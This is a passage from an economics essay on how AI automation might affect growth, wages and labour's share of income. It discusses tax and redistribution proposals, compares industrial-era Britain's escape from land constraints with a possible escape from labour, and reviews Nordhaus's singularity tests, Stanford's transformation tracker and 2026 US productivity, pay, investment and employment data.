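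Countries would also have to cooperate, since fast growth makes it easier to escape a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with the lower tax. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years if the return is 5%, and in less than a year if it is 100%.

A tax on land and natural resources avoids both problems, because nobody can stop producing land or move it abroad. It can't raise more than those resources earn, about 5% of income. The tax would not stop fortunes from diverging, but it could fund a basic income. If workers now receive 60% of income, 5% of output would equal everything they earn today once output had risen twelvefold. A flat tax on consumption could raise more without discouraging saving, but Trammell and Patel note that it wouldn't stop wealth from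 concentrating either.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. His model doesn't estimate what this would cost, because he assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whoever owns it. Trammell and Patel would give small investors better access to private companies, tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones. They think inheritance taxes discourage saving less than other capital taxes do, because people had meant to spend much of the money they leave behind.

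Another proposal is to steer technology towards complementing workers. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that maximises wage growth by slowing automation from year 14 of their baseline scenario. Wages then rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have produced. If the loss were 95%, workers would be better off with full automation and a transfer of just over 5% of its output than with steering, even if steering gave them everything the slower economy produced. Trammell and Korinek conclude that permanent steering would probably be very inefficient and so very hard to maintain.

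That comparison assumes the transfer would happen. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, and some economists think democracy spread because industry needed workers who could organise. Trammell and Patel reply that people might keep political power without being needed in production, and that redistribution should be easier once it no longer discourages work. Steering would at least preserve workers' bargaining power for a time. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that governments need policies they can adapt as the transition unfolds, because the scenarios differ so much. A temporary slowdown fits that advice better than a permanent one, since most of the lost output in Korinek and Suh's simulation comes late.

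## Comparing land then with labour now, and what current data show

How soon governments need such policies depends on how close the economy is to growing without more workers. The essay that credited Britain's takeoff to substituting steam power for land argues that AI could similarly free production from labour.

In both periods, a new sector grew quickly while an old constraint held back the rest of the economy. Between 1600 and 1800, English towns and workshops expanded, but people still needed land for food, fuel and fodder. Since about 1970, the software industry has expanded in an economy that still needs people for most work.

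### Two conditions for escaping the shortage of workers

AI could end the dependence on labour only if AI systems, including robots, produced most of the economy's output. The supply chain behind them, from chip design to construction and electricity generation, would also have to need little labour.

Let a be AI's share of the economy, including its supply chain, and l the fraction of that income that goes to workers. If labour receives 60% of income everywhere else:

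labour's share of national income = a × l + (1 − a) × 60%

| AI's share of the economy | Labour's share if AI's supply chain pays workers 5% | Labour's share if it pays them 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 59% |
| 50% | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 11% | 51% |

Growth would therefore still depend on workers even if AI took over nearly the whole economy, as long as people still had to build the chips and power stations. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is evidence only about the first condition.

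Economists can check the second condition from today's accounts, without predicting what AI will be able to do. But a low labour share today wouldn't prove that the supply chain could expand without workers. Labour could be a small expense and still be hard to replace, like coal in nineteenth-century Britain. Labour's share would then rise as machines multiplied, so a better test is whether it stays low while the supply chain grows quickly.

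### How land and labour differ

Land had few uses compared with labour. It supplied food, fuel, fodder, timber and fibre, and coal and imported cotton replaced much of this. Even so, in 1860 the exponent on land in England's production function was still more than half its old value. For labour, the payroll data in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) distinguish more than 730 occupations. Kishtainy points out that to replace labour completely, machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. AI is more general than the steam engine, since one model can write software, answer customers and summarise documents, so the comparison with land is more convincing for office work than for physical work.

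England's population also more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, which supported rents by raising demand for food and held wages down by increasing competition for work. By contrast, total hours worked in American business have grown by only 0.4% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If workers face more competition in the coming decades, it will come from machines, which can multiply much faster than people.

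When English production came to need less land, labour was still scarce, and growth settled at 1–2% a year. If production came to need little labour, natural resources would be the main remaining fixed factor, and their small share of income could allow much faster growth. England's experience is therefore a poor guide to how fast growth might become, even if the mechanism is the same.

### What the landowners' experience predicts for workers

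Landowners' share of British income fell from 22% in 1770 to 9% in 1860, but their rents almost doubled because the economy grew 4.6-fold. Suppose labour's share now fell in the same proportion, from 60% to 25%. If output also grew 4.6-fold and the workforce stayed the same, wages would almost double. If output only doubled, wages would fall by 18%.

Rents held up partly because people still needed land to grow food, so land remained a complement to the inputs that were multiplying. Wages would hold up in the same way only if some human work stayed hard to replace. Landowners' fortunes also varied widely, depending on whether they had coal under their fields or a growing town nearby. Workers' fortunes would probably vary as much, depending on whether their skills still complemented machines.

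The British case is a weaker guide to hardship. Landowners were rich and could invest their rents in the industries that were reducing the need for land. Most workers can't make similar investments, because their main asset is their ability to work. They also need an income to live, whereas a field can lie idle if its rent falls to zero. But workers are also customers and voters, and some will pay extra for services from other people, whereas nobody paid extra for iron because making it had used up woodland.

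### Labour in the AI supply chain

Economists have done little to measure how much labour AI services need along their whole supply chain. The closest measure is the Stanford lab's network-adjusted private capital share, the fraction of the money spent on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every supplier. The table shows an example calculation, using invented numbers, for a server that sells for $10,000.

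| Stage | Sales | Paid to suppliers | Wages | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server assembler | $10,000 | $8,000 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Makers of chips and other parts | $8,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Suppliers of materials and services | $3,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Whole chain | | | $4,300 | $5,700 |

Workers along the whole supply chain receive 43% of a server's price, and capital receives 57%. The assembler's wages are only 8% of the price, so its accounts alone understate how much labour servers need. If the assembler replaced all its workers and prices stayed the same, capital's share would rise to 65%. If the makers of parts did so instead, it would rise to 77%. At 100%, machines would make servers without any paid human work, as in the simplest model of machines that build machines.

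The measure also shows how far investment alone could expand production. With an elasticity of substitution of one, doubling the capital along this chain without adding workers would raise server production by 48%. If capital's share were 95%, production would rise by 93%.

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the share for American electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century. So there is no sign yet that the second condition is getting closer.

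Electronics are only part of what AI needs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds for computing equipment and one-third for real estate and power infrastructure. If machines made the equipment without labour, and workers still received 60% of the spending on real estate and power, labour would receive about 20% of the total cost.

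### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposed a wider set of tests. He defined a singularity as growth that keeps accelerating because information technology replaces other inputs, and dated it from the year growth passes 20%.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital. In one simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth rises gradually for decades and then exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages also grow faster and faster, although labour's share of income approaches zero. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share reaches 80%.

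The table gives the results from the draft version, Nordhaus (2017).

| Test | Result for the United States |
|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Unclear: estimates are close to one |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Is capital rising faster and faster relative to output? | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
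| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly |
| Are the statistics missing rapid productivity growth? | No: industries that use information technology show no general surge |

Nordhaus extended the two rising trends and found that an acceleration was about a century away or more. His estimate based on capital's share was 2100, give or take 20 years. In the third quarter of 2026, non-labour income was 47.3% of the total in nonfarm business. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, that share would reach 80% in about 2096. At the past year's rate of nearly one percentage point a year, it would reach 80% in the 2060s, but one year of data is too little to establish a trend.

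Nordhaus warned that this measure of capital's share includes depreciation and some labour income. The larger weakness is that the extrapolation assumes machines will keep replacing workers at the old pace, which people who expect transformative AI dispute.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford lab's Transformation Tracker, first called the Takeoff Tracker, updates the idea with twelve US indicators. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It dropped the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because both are hard to estimate regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio would fall if an economy that runs on capital produced more and more from each machine.

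To judge each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It simulates how far the indicator could move by chance from the trend's 2010 level, then compares the simulations with the latest one-year average. An average above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral.

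| Indicator | Evidence on 1 July 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Every model of explosive growth |
| TFP growth | Neutral | Faster research and new ideas |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Automated production |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Return on capital, expected growth |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Capital replacing labour |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Machines that build machines |
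| Highest network-adjusted capital share | Neutral | Machines that build machines |
| Computing and similar equipment, share of all equipment | Mild | Investment shifting to AI |
| Software, share of software and R&D assets | Mild | Investment shifting to AI |
| Software and R&D, share of business assets | Strong | Investment shifting to AI |
| Energy use growth | Neutral | Physical scale of the expansion |
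| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Physical scale of the expansion |

In the lab's June report, two indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral. By July, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either month.

An indicator can count as "strong evidence" without any recent change in its trend. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and chance variation exceeds 2.5 points only 5% of the time. By 2026 the indicator is 4.8 points above its 2010 level and counts as strong evidence, even though it has only continued its old trend. Both of the tracker's strong indicators fit this description. The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. The neutral readings on output and productivity are more informative for detecting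 a new acceleration.

If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve indicators would have a 20% chance of showing mild or strong evidence, so about two would do so anyway. The actual count of six is well above that, but several of the series overlap and would tend to rise together.

### Productivity, pay and investment in 2026

US productivity rose by 2.4% over the full year. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The latest quarterly figure is higher. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are unreliable. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first estimate, which was 1.3 points lower.

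Productivity growth has returned to its long-run average after a slow decade. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the improvement to causes that came before generative AI, though they expect AI to have large effects later. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the gains so far predate AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

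Manufacturing is a more direct test of whether machines are multiplying. American manufacturing output has grown by only 0.1% a year since late 2019, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. But the United States imports much of its computing equipment, so a boom in machines might appear first in other countries' statistics.

Labour's share of nonfarm business income was 52.7% in the third quarter, a record low. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the year, much less than productivity. Models in which machines replace workers predict this pattern, but a rise in profit margins would also produce it without any automation. The long decline in labour's share also began well before generative AI.

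*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), gives scenarios with which these changes can be compared. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. For this to happen, labour's share would have to fall by almost four percentage points a year on average, about four times as fast as it did in the past year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

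Investment has changed far more than output. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested over $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion in 2020. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their operations generate. He projects that AI investment in the United States will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's railway or electrification booms took.

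By itself, this is evidence about saving and investment, not about whether capital is replacing labour. If AI equipment earned 11% a year, roughly the average gross return on American capital, investing 3.6% of GDP would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, before subtracting the cost of replacing old chips. Adding ten points would require a return of nearly 280%. In Solow's model, an investment boom of this size can happen without a lasting rise in growth. Returns that stayed high as the amount of equipment grew would be much better evidence that capital was replacing labour.

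### Jobs

National totals can hide large losses in particular occupations, as they did for the handloom weavers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and April 2026, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

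The gap is much wider for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment shrank by 3.8% a year in the exposed occupations, a total fall of about 12%, while it grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers and rose among young home health aides. Since this age group made up only 7.4% of the workforce in the sample, its losses barely affect the total.

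The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Occupations where people mostly work alongside AI showed no clear pattern. The task models predict this difference when machines replace workers in some jobs and complement them in others.

Other studies disagree about the cause. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI cut junior jobs sharply compared with other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged employees to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. The losses among young workers look real, but AI's part in them is uncertain. They also provide little evidence about whether growth is about to accelerate.

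### Why a research-led acceleration might give little warning

Nordhaus expected clear warning signs long before workers became unnecessary, because in his model capital gradually replaces labour, and capital's share of income climbs for decades before growth passes 20%. But he noted that the model covers substitution and leaves out the separate mechanism in which research speeds itself up.

A research-led acceleration could begin inside a few companies. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this work hardly registers in national statistics. Statisticians generally value research that a company does for its own use at what it cost, so its measured value stays the same even if the same spending produces twice as much progress. GDP rises noticeably only when the better models do a large amount of other work.

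Growth could then change quickly. Suppose AI services start at 0.5% of GDP and double every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year.

| Year | AI's share of GDP | Economic growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 13% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 36% | 24% |

In year 3, growth would still look like that of an ordinary good year, but by year 7 it would be above 20%. Companies might be unable to build data centres and power stations fast enough to sustain the doubling, which would leave more time to notice. But the tracker averages each indicator over a year, which delays the signal.

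Interest rates might react sooner, because they depend partly on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the saving equation used for automated production, with impatience of 2% and η of 2, savers require a return of 6% if they expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 12% if they expect 5% growth. Real interest rates are the only indicator that moved up between the tracker's two readings, but they are still within their normal range, and heavy borrowing for data centres could raise them too. They also would not rise ahead of an acceleration that investors did not expect.
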